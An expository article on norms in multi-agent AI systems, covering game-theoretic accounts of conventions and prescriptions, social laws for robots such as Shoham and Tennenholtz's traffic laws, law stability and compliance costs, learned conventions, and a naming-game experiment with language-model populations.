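# Norms of coordination and other norms in multi-agent AI systems: conventions, imposed prescriptions and Pareto-inferior outcomes

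## Norms and the games they govern

A norm is a rule or pattern of conduct that others expect each member of a group to follow. In many countries, norms include driving on the right, paying taxes and keeping off a neighbour's land. Philosophers, sociologists and economists have long asked where such rules come from and why people keep them. Since the early 1990s, computer scientists have asked similar questions about multi-agent systems, in which several programs or robots (the agents) each choose their own actions in a shared environment. These agents can collide, compete for the same resource or undo one another's work, and norms are one way to prevent this.

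Early AI research on norms took its theory from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Saam and Harrer (1999) complained in *Simulating Norms, Social Inequality, and Functional Change in Artificial Societies* that sociology had contributed almost nothing to this research, despite having studied norms for over a century. Game theory offered a clear account of how a norm can help agents coordinate. But many norms require sacrifices or protect people who are already well off, and some leave a whole group worse off than it needs to be. It is much less clear that coordination explains these norms.

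### Two senses of "norm"

The word "norm" has two everyday senses. If nearly everyone in an office arrives at nine, arriving at nine is a norm only in the sense that people regularly do it. Not reading a colleague's letters is a norm in the sense that people must not read them, and it would remain one even if several people did. Cecconi, Andrighetto and Conte (2013) call the first kind "regularities", which emerge spontaneously from behaviour, and the second "obligations", which someone creates deliberately.

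An observer can easily measure regularities by counting, but as Saam and Harrer point out, counting cannot distinguish an agent that obeys a rule from one that has a habit or wants to avoid a penalty. Suppose a delivery robot always keeps to the right of a corridor. Its program may have no command for moving left, or it may expect oncoming robots to keep right, lose points for every trip on the wrong side, or follow a rule that robots ought to keep right. The record of its movements could be identical in all four cases, but its behavior would differ considerably from case to case if the corridor changed or the penalty disappeared.

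The sociologist Max Weber counted conduct as normative only when the person treats the rule as binding. He attributed other regularities to custom or to similar interests, as in a market. Émile Durkheim wanted a criterion that outsiders could observe, so he took sanctions (rewards or penalties for following or breaking a norm) as the sign that a norm exists. A definition that Saam and Harrer trace to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart combines both senses: a norm is "a prescribed guide for conduct or action which is generally complied with".

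Multi-agent systems researcher Daniel Villatoro notes that the AI literature uses "norms", "social laws" and "conventions" for the same concept. He also notes that a norm of greeting people applies in a different kind of situation from a norm of recycling. Game theory can describe this difference.

### Choosing a side of the road

A game, in the technical sense, consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player in every possible outcome. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player wants an outcome. It need not be money, and a player who maximises it need not be selfish. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) stress in their textbook *Multiagent Systems* that an agent can want good things to happen to others.

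Take two drivers who approach each other in a country without traffic rules. In each cell of the table, driver A's payoff comes first.

| | B drives left | B drives right |
|---|---|---|
| A drives left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A drives right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The drivers want exactly the same thing. To predict what they will do, game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. In a table this small, one can find the equilibria by checking each cell to see whether either player would do better by switching, as Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) teach their students to do. If both drive left, a driver who switches lowers its payoff from 1 to 0, so left–left is an equilibrium. Right–right is another, for the same reason. If A drives left and B drives right, either could raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by switching, so that outcome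 is not an equilibrium.

This is a coordination game because it has two stable outcomes, or equilibria, and the players do best by matching their choices. The two equilibria are equally good, so a driver cannot tell from the table which one the other driver is aiming for.

In *The Emergence of Norms* (1977), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that certain types of norm are possible solutions to problems posed by certain types of social situation. Her method, which she called rational reconstruction, shows how a norm could have arisen and why that would make sense, without claiming that it actually arose that way. When a coordination problem recurs, people hit on a solution and repeat it until it becomes a coordination norm. When the problem is new, an authority may have to issue the norm. Her examples, as reported in the legal scholar Sunstein's review *Where Do Norms Come From?*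 (2016), include dress, etiquette, the acceptance of legal tender and which side of the road to drive on.

Many coordination norms are conventions, which are patterns that each agent prefers to follow if the others do, though another pattern would also have worked. Ullmann-Margalit took this part of her account largely from Thomas Schelling and David Lewis. She added that a coordination norm is more than a regularity because it is backed by social pressure, which "slightly changes" the payoffs in favour of the established outcome. Sunstein thinks "slightly" is an understatement, since heavy social pressure can change payoffs a great deal. He also doubts that the pressure is always present. For example, someone who goes to the wrong railway station to meet friends may feel stupid but would hardly feel ashamed.

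### The prisoner's dilemma

In other games, the players' interests are partly opposed. Shoham and Leyton-Brown give the example of two people who share a network. Standard software slows down when the network is congested, but a defective version does not. If both people use the standard version, each has a delay of 1 millisecond. If both use the defective version, each has a delay of 3 milliseconds. If only one uses the defective version, that person has no delay and the other has a delay of 4 milliseconds. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which appears here with payoffs in place of delays.

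| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, and it gives each of them 1, although both would get 3 if they cooperated. Other payoffs give the same game as long as defecting against a cooperator yields the most, followed by mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, then cooperating against a defector.

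Mutual defection is Pareto-inferior because another feasible outcome is better for at least one player and worse for none. This standard is deliberately modest because players' payoff units are not comparable, so adding payoffs cannot show which outcome is better. Shoham and Leyton-Brown compare the problem to receiving payments in two currencies with unknown exchange rates. Ten units of one and three of the other must be worth more than nine and three, but many other pairs cannot be ranked. By this test, the outcome with payoffs of 5 and 0 is not Pareto-inferior, even though it is grossly unequal, because every other outcome gives the defector less.

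A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting, but all are worse off if all defect than if all cooperate. Rational players who meet only once will defect even if they agree beforehand to cooperate, since each still gains by breaking the agreement. Cooperation becomes possible if they expect to keep meeting indefinitely.

Ullmann-Margalit's answer was what she called a prisoner's dilemma (PD) norm, "backed by appropriate sanctions". She thought paying income tax, voting, keeping promises and not cutting across a neighbour's lawn fit this pattern. The need for such norms grows with the number of people involved and with how often they face the dilemma. Her most detailed example has two soldiers manning mortars under attack, each tempted to run while the other holds the position. Mines behind the soldiers would keep them at their posts, as would military discipline with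 punishment for deserters, or a sense of honour that made running away unthinkable.

The philosopher Piper (1988), in her *Review of Edna Ullman-Margalit's The Emergence of Norms*, objected that measures like these replace the dilemma with an easier game rather than solving it. If a penalty takes 3 points from anyone who defects in the game in the table, defecting pays 2 against a cooperator and −2 against a defector, while cooperating still pays 3 and 0. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Players who care only about their own payoffs cannot make this change from inside the original game, because they would face the same temptation to cheat on an agreement to set up the penalty. Piper raised a parallel objection about coordination. If a law already requires driving on the right, drivers no longer have a coordination problem,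 and citing the law does not explain how they would have solved it without one.

This seems right as a criticism of the claim that norms *emerge* from such games. It counts for less against someone who designs a multi-agent system, because the designer is not a player and can change the game. The designer needs to know how a norm will affect the agents once it is in place, and whether it would have arisen by itself is often irrelevant.

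Sometimes society wants players to stay in a prisoner's dilemma. Competing firms, for example, would all earn more if they kept prices high together, but antitrust law is meant to stop them. An outcome is Pareto-inferior only relative to a particular set of players, so one that is bad for all the firms may still be good for their customers, who are not players in the game.

### A stable outcome that favours one player

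In the third game, a couple want to see a film together but disagree about which one. Shoham and Leyton-Brown use its traditional name, the Battle of the Sexes. The wife's payoff comes first.

| | Husband picks her favourite | Husband picks his favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Wife picks her favourite | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Wife picks his favourite | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Going to the same film is an equilibrium whichever film it is, and neither outcome is Pareto-inferior to the other, since switching between them always leaves one spouse worse off. There is also an equilibrium in which both choose at random, each picking their own favourite two times in three. They then often end up at different films, and each gets an average payoff of only 2/3, less than the 1 that a spouse gets by always giving way. A rule that favours one side can therefore be better for the other side than having no rule.

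Suppose the couple have settled on seeing her favourite every time. If he went to his own film alone, his payoff would fall from 1 to 0, but hers would fall from 2 to 0, closing the gap between them. Ullmann-Margalit was interested in such situations, where the arrangement is an equilibrium but the disadvantaged party can threaten to break it for the sake of equality or better terms, even though it would also lose out. Examples include a strike and a threat to leave a marriage.

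The favoured party can protect its position by using force, sharing some of the benefits, or obscuring how large they are. Ullmann-Margalit thought norms protected it best, and called norms that do this norms of partiality. Once a norm requires the arrangement to continue, she argued in a passage Piper quotes, people judge a departure from it "as being wrong or subversive" and no longer only as disadvantageous or risky. Her main examples were private property and inheritance, which in her view preserve the position of the "haves" and their descendants. Such norms also hide the exercise of power behind them because they are impersonal in form.

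This is the least settled part of her scheme. Sunstein observes that she had trouble finding clear examples, that inheritance depends more on law than on social norms, and that one can just as easily explain property as the solution to a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone would otherwise take from everyone else. Grimalda (2001), in *A Survey on the Nature, Reasons for Compliance and Emergence of Social Norms*, treats the Battle of the Sexes as a coordination problem, on the grounds that the players' shared interest in matching outweighs their disagreement. Both readings of the game are defensible, because the payoffs show who gains from a norm but not whether the players adopted it to coordinate or one of them needed it to keep an advantage.

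### The complaint of 1995

By the mid-1990s, game theory had a place for norms in situations of conflict and inequality as well as coordination, but AI had mainly taken up the coordination part. In 1995 Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi observed that AI researchers treated a norm as a constraint that reduces the set of actions available to agents so that they can coordinate. The standard example was the social law, a set of restrictions that a designer places on agents' actions before the system runs.

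Conte and Castelfranchi thought the gap went back to game theory, which had not "produced a general theory of norms as prescriptions", as they put it in *Cognitive and Social Action* (quoted by Saam and Harrer). A prescription is a rule addressed to agents as something they ought to do, whether or not it suits their goals. Conte and Castelfranchi wanted one theory that would cover both prescriptions and conventions. Their later paper *From conventions to prescriptions* describes a split in the literature, with AI researchers and theorists of rationality explaining norms as conventions and philosophers of law, including Hart, explaining them as prescriptions.

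Ullmann-Margalit's typology leaves that gap open because it sorts norms by the problem they solve, and solutions to the same problem can affect an agent in quite different ways. The mortarmen, for example, can be kept at their posts by mines, discipline or honour. A norm can act on an agent in four ways: by removing actions, fixing expectations, changing payoffs or creating an obligation.

Removing an action deletes a row or column from the payoff table, so a robot with no command for driving on the left cannot do it. Fixing expectations leaves the table unchanged, but each player now knows what the others will do. That is enough for choosing a side of the road, but it doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player who is certain that the other will cooperate can get 5 by defecting. Changing payoffs, for example with a fine, makes the prescribed action the profitable one as long as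 someone is there to impose the fine.

Obligation is harder to see in a payoff table. Sunstein asks whether people would follow a norm if nobody were watching, and thinks most would still pay their taxes because they believe it is right. Castelfranchi (2013) repeated an objection first made eighteen years earlier, that theories of norms overlooked the power of obligation to give an agent a new goal. Obligation also differs from removing an action from an agent's options, because an obligated agent can still break the rule.

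## Norms as restrictions on an agent's actions

In the early 1990s, a Stanford project called Gofer planned to put about a hundred mobile robots in a new building and let members of the department program them individually. A single programmer could in principle plan for every collision and bottleneck, but might have to rewrite every program whenever a robot joined or left. The robots could instead negotiate or appeal to a central controller whenever two were about to collide, but with a hundred robots, they might have to negotiate at every step.

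Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, proposed social laws as a middle course, building on a 1992 conference paper about traffic laws for robots. Every programmer obeys restrictions the designer set in advance and can rely on the others to do the same. If all robots keep to the right of marked paths, a programmer can no longer use plans that involve driving on the left, but doesn't have to worry about head-on collisions.

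### Two traffic laws

Shoham and Tennenholtz tested the idea on an n by n grid of cells, like the aisles of a warehouse. At each step a robot moves to a neighbouring cell or stays where it is, and robots collide when they occupy the same cell. Occasionally a robot receives a target cell to visit.

Traffic Law 1 is for robots that cannot sense each other. It requires them all to follow a single loop through every cell of the grid without stopping. Every robot advances one cell per step, so the gaps between them never change and they never collide. The drawback is that the loop is n² cells long. On a grid with n = 100, the loop has 10,000 cells, so a robot must travel 9,999 steps to return to the cell it has just left. Reaching a random target takes about 5,000 steps on average, against about 67 for a robot that has the grid to itself and can go straight there. The law also fixes every move,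 so the programmers have nothing to decide.

Traffic Law 2 assumes that a robot can sense others one cell away, including diagonally, and that the number of robots, m, grows no faster than the square root of n. That would mean something like ten robots on the 100 by 100 grid. The law works as follows:

- A coarse grid of one-way roads divides the floor into blocks 2m cells wide. Neighbouring roads run in opposite directions.
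- At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first. If two arrive together, the one travelling along a column has priority.
- A robot may turn only a small, fixed number of times before it leaves the roads for the block that contains its target.
- Inside the block, it enters along a set row, waits for the other robots to clear, and then has an exact number of steps in which to visit its target and reach a set corner. A robot that entered earlier is therefore always closer to that corner, and the two cannot meet.

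Under this law no robots collide, and a robot that could reach its target in t steps if it were alone can always do so in t + 2n + o(n) steps, where o(n) is a remainder that becomes negligible compared with n as the grid grows. A trip of n steps takes about three times as long as it would on an empty grid. With n = 100, that is about 300 steps plus the remainder, which may not be negligible on a grid this small. Short trips are slowed proportionally more, because the 2n comes from the compulsory wait inside the block, which applies even when the target is close.

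The wait saves energy, however, because a robot can switch off its engine while it waits. If robots can start again easily after a stop, the designer can drop the wait, and trips then take only slightly longer than on an empty grid. Shoham and Tennenholtz concluded that robots with good acceleration may be more valuable than a sophisticated communication scheme.

Another of their laws shows that Traffic Law 1 is slow partly because it is a poor law, and not only because the robots lack sensors. This other law also sends robots round the grid without sensors or stops, but lets each choose its own path across the middle on every lap. A robot can then reach any single target in at most 4n steps, or 400 on the same grid, though it may need several laps to reach several targets.

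### Useful laws and the difficulty of finding them

To cover settings other than grids, Shoham and Tennenholtz described an agent by the states it can be in and the actions it can take. A social law is a list of bans, each of which forbids an action in any state where a given condition holds. An action's possible results depend on the law in force. Without traffic rules, a car that turns left at a crossroads may complete the turn or hit another car, but under the right rules the only possible result is a completed turn.

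The designer then chooses focal states, the ones an agent may need to reach or start from. A law is useful if, for any two focal states, an agent in the first has a lawful plan that is guaranteed to reach the second, whatever lawful actions the other agents take. Each new ban makes the other agents more predictable but also leaves the agent with fewer actions to plan with. A ban on all movement, for example, would prevent every collision but would not be useful, because agents could not move between focal states.

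Finding a useful law is NP-complete. A computer can check whether a proposed law is useful in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method that finds a useful law in every case. Trying every law is impractical for all but tiny systems. If there are 50 combinations of state and action to allow or forbid, there are 2⁵⁰ possible laws, or about a million billion. A polynomial-time method for finding useful laws would also provide a way to solve thousands of other problems in polynomial time, including the logic puzzle that Shoham and Tennenholtz used in their proof. No such method is known for any of them.

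They identified two situations in which the search becomes tractable. In one, only a few transitions can change any given state, the number of focal states is fixed, and any two focal states are connected by a short plan that passes through the same states every time. The problem is NP-complete again if the number of focal states is not fixed, or if the plans can be long or can vary in the states they pass through.

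The other situation is probably more common in engineering. An agent's state often consists of separate components, such as a robot's location, its orientation and the position of its arm, and only a few laws affect each one. A law about shutting windows, for example, doesn't affect where a robot ends up after a turn. If the components are few and simple enough, a computer can find a useful law in polynomial time.

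Designers may also want bans with more elaborate conditions, such as a ban that applies only where some group of agents could force a certain outcome. Galimullin and Kuijer (2024) proved in *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions* that the search is still NP-complete with such conditions.

These results matter less in practice because a designer has to find a law only once, before the system runs, and so has time for a long computation. People also find good laws without any search. For example, they can see without simulating anyone's route that keeping right prevents head-on collisions. A more serious difficulty arises when the designer does not know in advance which agents will take part. The agents may then have to arrive at a rule themselves by trial and error.

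### Forbidding no more than necessary

Traffic Law 1 is useful by the definition above, so usefulness is a low standard. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, suggested choosing a minimal law, a useful law that would stop being useful if the designer lifted any of its bans.

Their main example has robots moving between stations on a ring. Each robot can see whether the two stations ahead of it and the two behind it are occupied. A law that makes every robot move clockwise at every step is useful, since the robots never collide and each eventually reaches every station. But it forbids a good deal that would do no harm. The minimal law has only two bans:

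- A robot may not stay put if the station directly behind it is occupied.
- A robot may not move backwards unless both stations behind it are free.

Suppose one robot is directly behind another. The robot in front may neither stay nor reverse, so it moves forward, and the one behind can do as it likes. If there is one free station between them, the robot in front may stay but not reverse, so the other can safely move into the gap. Moving forward is always allowed, so every robot can still reach every station. Relaxing either ban would let the robot in front stop or reverse into the path of the one behind. The designer could then prevent collisions only by restricting forward movement, which would create a different law rather than a looser version of this one.

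Fitoussi and Tennenholtz valued this freedom because goals and equipment change, and a robot with more lawful options is more likely to cope without a new law. But more than one law can be minimal. The couple choosing a film will end up at the same one if a law forbids both of them her favourite, or if it forbids both of them his. Each law is minimal, because lifting any ban would allow them to choose different films. Minimality limits how much a law forbids, but it does not determine which of them has to give up their favourite.

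Minimal laws can also require more capable agents. The clockwise law works for robots without sensors, whereas the minimal law fails if a robot cannot see behind it. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz therefore proposed simplicity as a rival criterion, under which a law is simpler if agents need to tell fewer situations apart to follow it. They give the example of a two-lane country road, where drivers may overtake by day when nothing is coming the other way. At night, with unreliable headlamps, a complete ban on overtaking might be better, although it forbids more.

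Fitoussi and Tennenholtz proved that deciding whether a designer can safely lift a single ban from a law is NP-hard. Once one agent has a new option, the other may need a plan that handles behaviour it can discover only while acting. Loosening the law is easy when each agent starts with a fixed plan, because a program can then go through the reachable states and ban only those actions that would stop the other agent from following its plan.

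### Whether self-interested agents would obey

All of these guarantees depend on agents obeying the laws. If one robot stops under Traffic Law 1, a robot directly behind it will drive into it, because the second robot cannot see the obstacle and the law requires it to keep moving. Shoham and Tennenholtz raised the problem at the end of their paper, asking "How vulnerable is the society to rogue agents?", and left it for later work. Wu, Huang and Wang (2026), in *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws*, still describe unconditional obedience as a basic assumption of the field and relaxing it as an urgent problem.

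Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, asked when a self-interested agent would obey a law. The agents in this theory are cautious and compare actions by their worst possible outcomes. Tennenholtz had in mind something like a contractor who has promised a client a certain number of completed tasks and cares about the guaranteed result rather than the average. A law is stable if, assuming the other agent obeys it, every permitted action guarantees an agent the same payoff, this payoff reaches a minimum set by the designer, and no forbidden action guarantees more.

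In the driving game from the previous section, a law against driving on the left is stable, because a driver who breaks it alone gets 0 instead of 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, a law against defecting guarantees each player 3, but it is unstable because a player who breaks it alone gets 5. A law against *cooperating* guarantees each player only 1, but it is stable because a player who breaks it alone gets 0. It is the only stable law in that game, provided the designer requires a guaranteed payoff of no more than 1. So a stable law can leave both players worse off than an unstable one would if both obeyed it.

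Tennenholtz's main result is that a law that leaves agents some choice can be stable where a rule that names one action for each agent is not. The proof uses a game with four actions, and the designer wants the agents to use only two of them, A and B. The table shows one agent's payoffs in a game of this kind, and the other agent's payoffs are similar.

| This agent's action | Other agent chooses A | Other agent chooses B | Worst case |
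|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C (forbidden) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D (forbidden) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If the designer tells both agents to choose A, an agent knows what the other will do and can get 2 by switching to D. If the designer tells the other agent to choose B, switching to C yields 2. But if the law only forbids C and D, each agent is free to choose A or B, so neither knows which the other will choose. C or D might then yield 0, whereas A and B both guarantee 1, so a cautious agent obeys the law.

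This works only if the agents are cautious in certain ways. An agent that maximises its average payoff, and believes that the other will choose A six times in ten, expects 1.2 from D but only 1 from obeying the law. Tennenholtz showed that the law also holds for agents that try to minimise regret, the difference between what they got and what they could have got had they known the other's choice. In the table, regret can reach 2 for C and D, but only 1 for A and B. Tennenholtz left open whether ordinary payoff-maximising agents would generally keep such laws.

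Some games have no stable law. If one agent wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to differ, one agent gains by switching, whatever pair of actions the law prescribes. Where stable laws exist, finding one is again NP-complete, although the problem becomes tractable if one agent has far fewer actions than the other.

### The cost of a restriction

An agent may also resist a law because it loses something by obeying. Alechina, Logan and Perelli, in *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms*, distinguish this cost of compliance from the cost of enforcement, which falls on whoever runs the system. A ban on smoking in public places has no compliance cost for a non-smoker but a high one for a smoker. Keeping out people without tickets may cost more at an open-air concert than at a metro station.

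In one example, one agent travels north–south through a crossing and another travels east–west, and they crash if they go at the same time. The norm works like a traffic light that stops one agent at each step, alternating between them. If the north–south agent is an ambulance, and stopping it for one step causes a loss of 100 while stopping the other agent causes a loss of 1, the average loss is 50.5 per step. The average falls to 1.99 if the light stops the ambulance only once in a hundred steps and the other agent the rest of the time, and to about 1.1 if it stops the ambulance once in a thousand.

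If the other agent must always be able to cross again eventually, the designer can keep lowering the average cost by making that agent wait longer. There is no best light of this kind, because reaching the limit of 1 would require counting ever longer intervals. Alechina and colleagues prove that, in general, minimising the average cost may require infinite memory. For certain kinds of objective, though, a computer can find a norm that comes as close to the minimum as the designer likes. Minimising the average may also make the other agent wait a very long time. The designer could instead limit the largest cost at any single step, but the ambulance must stop at some point for the other agent to cross safely, so here the largest cost is 100 however rarely the ambulance stops.

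These calculations require the designer to know how much each agent loses from each ban. Wu and colleagues start from the problem that only the agents know this. Suppose a robot loses 2 for every banned action and a law bans five of its actions. If the designer reimburses whatever loss the robot reports, the robot can report 4 per action and collect 20 instead of 10.

Their solution is an auction in which agents report their costs and the designer chooses both a law and the payments. The designer knows how likely different costs are but not the actual costs, and assigns a value to each property the law should secure, such as the absence of collisions. The auction selects the law with the highest expected value after payments. The payments are set so that agents do best by reporting their true costs and no agent expects to lose by taking part. The central computation is harder in the worst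 case than the NP-complete problems above, so Wu and colleagues translate it into a form that standard optimisation software can handle.

The model assumes that every ban burdens a given agent equally, which seems unrealistic because closing a robot's only exit would count the same as closing a detour. Wu and colleagues defend the assumption for cases where agents can give only a rough average. A more basic limitation is that the model doesn't address whether an agent that could still break the law would obey it after taking the money. The payments give an agent a reason to report honestly and accept the law, but once the law takes effect, the model deletes the forbidden actions.

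### Preventing violations and punishing them

Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum, in *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, distinguish two ways to forbid an action. Regimentation makes it impossible to violate a norm, while enforcement responds to violations after they happen. On a metro, a barrier that opens only for a valid ticket is regimentation, and an inspector who fines passengers without tickets is enforcement. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, treat the choice between the two as a design problem separate from the choice of norm.

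In Shoham and Tennenholtz's model of social laws, a forbidden action leads to no next state, as if the agent could not perform it. But a real robot that keeps to the right can still steer left, and it keeps right only because its programmer obeyed the law. The law removes options from the programmer's plans without changing the machine. Only a designer who controls the programs or the physical surroundings can make the forbidden action impossible.

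A designer with that control can use restrictions to do much more than help agents coordinate. If players in the prisoner's dilemma have no way to defect, both get 3, even though each would prefer 5. If the couple's cinema shows only the wife's favourite film, the husband has nothing to bargain with. Neither case requires the agents to share an interest in the outcome, or even to know that there is a norm. The restrictions work because the designer has the power to impose them, and they can serve one agent's interests as easily as everyone's.

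Punishment works only if someone detects the violation, and it does not prevent accidental violations. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz point out that a robot with a faulty sensor may misjudge its situation and take an unlawful action.

Some norms are hard to build in as restrictions. Shoham and Tennenholtz imagined laws that require robots to return shared tools to their places or to report where they left them. A designer can force such an act by deleting every alternative at a particular moment, much as Traffic Law 1 forces robots to keep moving. But if the robot only has to return the tool at some point, there may be no particular moment at which the designer can delete the alternatives.

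Prevention also rules out justified exceptions. If a barrier closes the crossing whenever the light is red, an ambulance has to wait even when the road is empty. If the only consequence of crossing is a fine, its driver can cross and an official can cancel the fine afterwards, but less scrupulous drivers can cross too.

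## Conventions among agents with a common interest

Agents that want the same thing can often coordinate without a designer, because each needs to know only what the others will do. In the driving game, they cannot infer this from the payoff table, so they need another source of information.

### Focal points and a cut-off telephone call

The economist Thomas Schelling described one source of conventions in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if neither could contact the other. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Any other time would have worked if both had picked it, but noon stands out, and people expect each other to notice this. Game theorists call such an option a focal point. People need some shared background to find one. Schelling's respondents came mostly from New Haven, Connecticut,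 and trains from New Haven arrive at Grand Central.

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis built on Schelling's work. In one of Lewis's examples, two people are talking on the telephone when the line goes dead. If both call back, each gets an engaged tone, and if both wait, they stay disconnected. Neither much minds who calls back.

| | B calls back | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A calls back | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
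| A waits | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone exchange used to cut off every local call after three minutes, and residents settled on having the original caller call back while the other person waited. The two people must do different things, but otherwise the problem is the same as choosing a side of the road, with two equally good equilibria.

Lewis thought that people could come to expect the same solution by agreeing on it, by noticing that it stands out, or by remembering what worked last time. His definition, as Grimalda sets it out, concerns a regularity in how members of a population behave in a recurring situation. The regularity is a convention if the following things are true:

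- Everyone conforms to it. In Oberlin, original callers call back and the people they called wait.
- Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
- Everyone has approximately the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. Both people want the connection back, and neither wants an engaged tone or silence.
- Everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that all but one do. If the original caller is going to call back, both people prefer that the other one wait.
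- Some alternative regularity would have served too, in that everyone would prefer general conformity to it if all but one conformed. The residents of Oberlin could have left it to the person who received the call to ring back. Lewis did not count an alternative that would be much worse for everyone.

All this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. An original caller who knows the convention but suspects that the other person doesn't may be unsure whether to call or wait. Nobody has to think through the endless chain, because a public agreement or a well-known precedent gives each person reason to expect conformity and to think that the others expect it too.

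### Why a convention needs no punishment

If the person who received the call breaks the convention by ringing back, both people get an engaged tone and the violator's payoff falls from 1 to 0. This loss comes from the failure to coordinate, so nobody has to detect the violation or impose a penalty. The other person loses too, but has no need to deter violations because the violator gains nothing from them.

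Verbeek (2009), in *Conventions, Norms and Law*, argues that occasional violations can strengthen a convention, because those involved see that they would have done better by following it. He also notes that a visitor to London who addresses a stranger in English and finds that the stranger doesn't speak it is surprised but not indignant, whereas someone whose partner has been unfaithful is likely to feel betrayed. Verbeek calls norms like speaking English in London mere conventions, and thinks that resentment and indignation give norms such as sexual fidelity a different kind of force.

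Lewis's definition no longer fits once the players' interests conflict enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, universal defection is stable without punishment, but it is not a convention, even if everyone expects it and this is common knowledge. The players have opposite preferences about who should exploit whom. A defector also prefers that the other player cooperate, which would raise its payoff from 1 to 5, so it does not want everyone to defect. The game also has no other equilibrium. Universal cooperation is not a convention either, because each player would rather defect even when everyone else cooperates.

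### How agents can learn a convention

Designers cannot always rely on focal points or prior agreement. Shoham and Tennenholtz imagined robots that have worked in a manufacturing plant for five years when a new set of parts arrives. The robots can assemble the parts with either of two attachment widgets, but if two robots use different widgets, a costly conversion is needed. The designer could not have specified which widget to use, because neither widget existed when the robots were built.

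After preliminary experiments in 1992, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, studied how agents in this position could learn a convention. They wanted a rule for choosing actions that depended only on an agent's own experience and did not mention particular actions or agents. This ruled out instructions such as "copy robot 17" or "choose the widget that comes first in the alphabet".

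At each step, two randomly chosen agents play a coordination game, in which each gets +1 if they choose the same action and −1 if they do not. Under the highest cumulative reward rule, an agent keeps a running total of the payoffs it has received from each action, and switches when another action has a higher total than its current one.

Suppose four robots, A, B, C and D, must choose a side of a corridor. B starts on the right and the others on the left, and all totals start at 0.

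| Who meets | Sides | Payoff to each | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | left, right | −1 | Each has −1 for its current side and 0 for the other. A switches to the right and B to the left. |
| B and C | left, left | +1 | Neither switches. |
| A and C | right, left | −1 | A now has −1 for both sides and C has 0 for both. Neither switches, because a tie is not enough. |
| A and B | right, left | −1 | A has −2 for right and −1 for left, so it switches to the left. B has 0 for left and −1 for right, so it stays. |

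All four robots now keep left. From here on every meeting is a match, so the totals for left can only rise. None of the robots had information about the whole group, and none aimed at a common rule. If their meetings had been different, they might all have ended up keeping right.

With two options, an agent following this rule does what most of the agents it has met did, because it can tell from each payoff what the other agent chose. In the example, A has met one robot on the right and then two on the left.

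Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that agents with a long enough memory will almost certainly reach a convention if they keep meeting, and will never leave it. They also proved that the number of meetings needed grows at least in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of agents, so doubling the population somewhat more than doubles this minimum. The limit arises because an agent that starts with a choice other than the eventual convention cannot change until it has met another agent. Among 100 agents, it takes about 260 random meetings before everyone has met someone.

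In simulations with 100 agents, more than 85% of the agents agreed within 800 meetings in 3,010 of 4,000 runs. The number of successful runs rose to 3,298 when agents erased their memories each time they switched options. Erasing memories helped because old payoffs reflect what other agents did before they switched. With a memory of suitable length, the agents came close to the theoretical maximum speed. Adding options slowed them only moderately, and the number of successful runs halved only when there were more than four times as many options.

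The same rule did much worse in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where two cooperators each gain 1, two defectors each lose 2, and a lone defector takes 3 from a cooperator. The agents eventually all cooperate, but so slowly that Shoham and Tennenholtz considered the rule useless for most practical purposes. Two defectors soon stop defecting because both lose by it, but a defector that meets a cooperator gains 3 and has reason to continue. Once all the agents cooperate, they keep doing so only because they compare past totals and do not work out what they could gain by defecting now. Agents that did work this out would stop cooperating.

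### A naming game for language models

Shoham and Tennenholtz's agents had no shared background, but large language models have a great deal because developers train them on enormous amounts of human text. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether language-model agents would form conventions of their own. These agents are programs in which a large language model chooses actions based on a text description of its situation.

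In the main experiment, 24 copies of the same model played a naming game. At each step, two agents chosen at random each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. The prompt told each agent to maximise its own points, and listed the letters and payoffs from its last five interactions. It described a game between two players and did not mention a population or a change of partner. The experimenters shuffled the list of letters every time so that agents could not coordinate by choosing whichever came first.

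Populations of all four models tested reached a consensus. Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so within 15 population rounds, where a round is long enough for each agent to play at least once on average. The older Llama 2 took longer. Consensus also emerged with 200 agents and with all 26 letters of the alphabet.

With the full alphabet, the populations always settled on A. Single agents with no history overwhelmingly chose A, so it seems to have been a focal point, like noon in Schelling's experiment. In the main experiment, which used ten letters other than A, single agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 2 showed no significant preference on their first move. Populations of these models still settled on some letters much more often than others, a pattern Flint Ashery and colleagues call collective bias.

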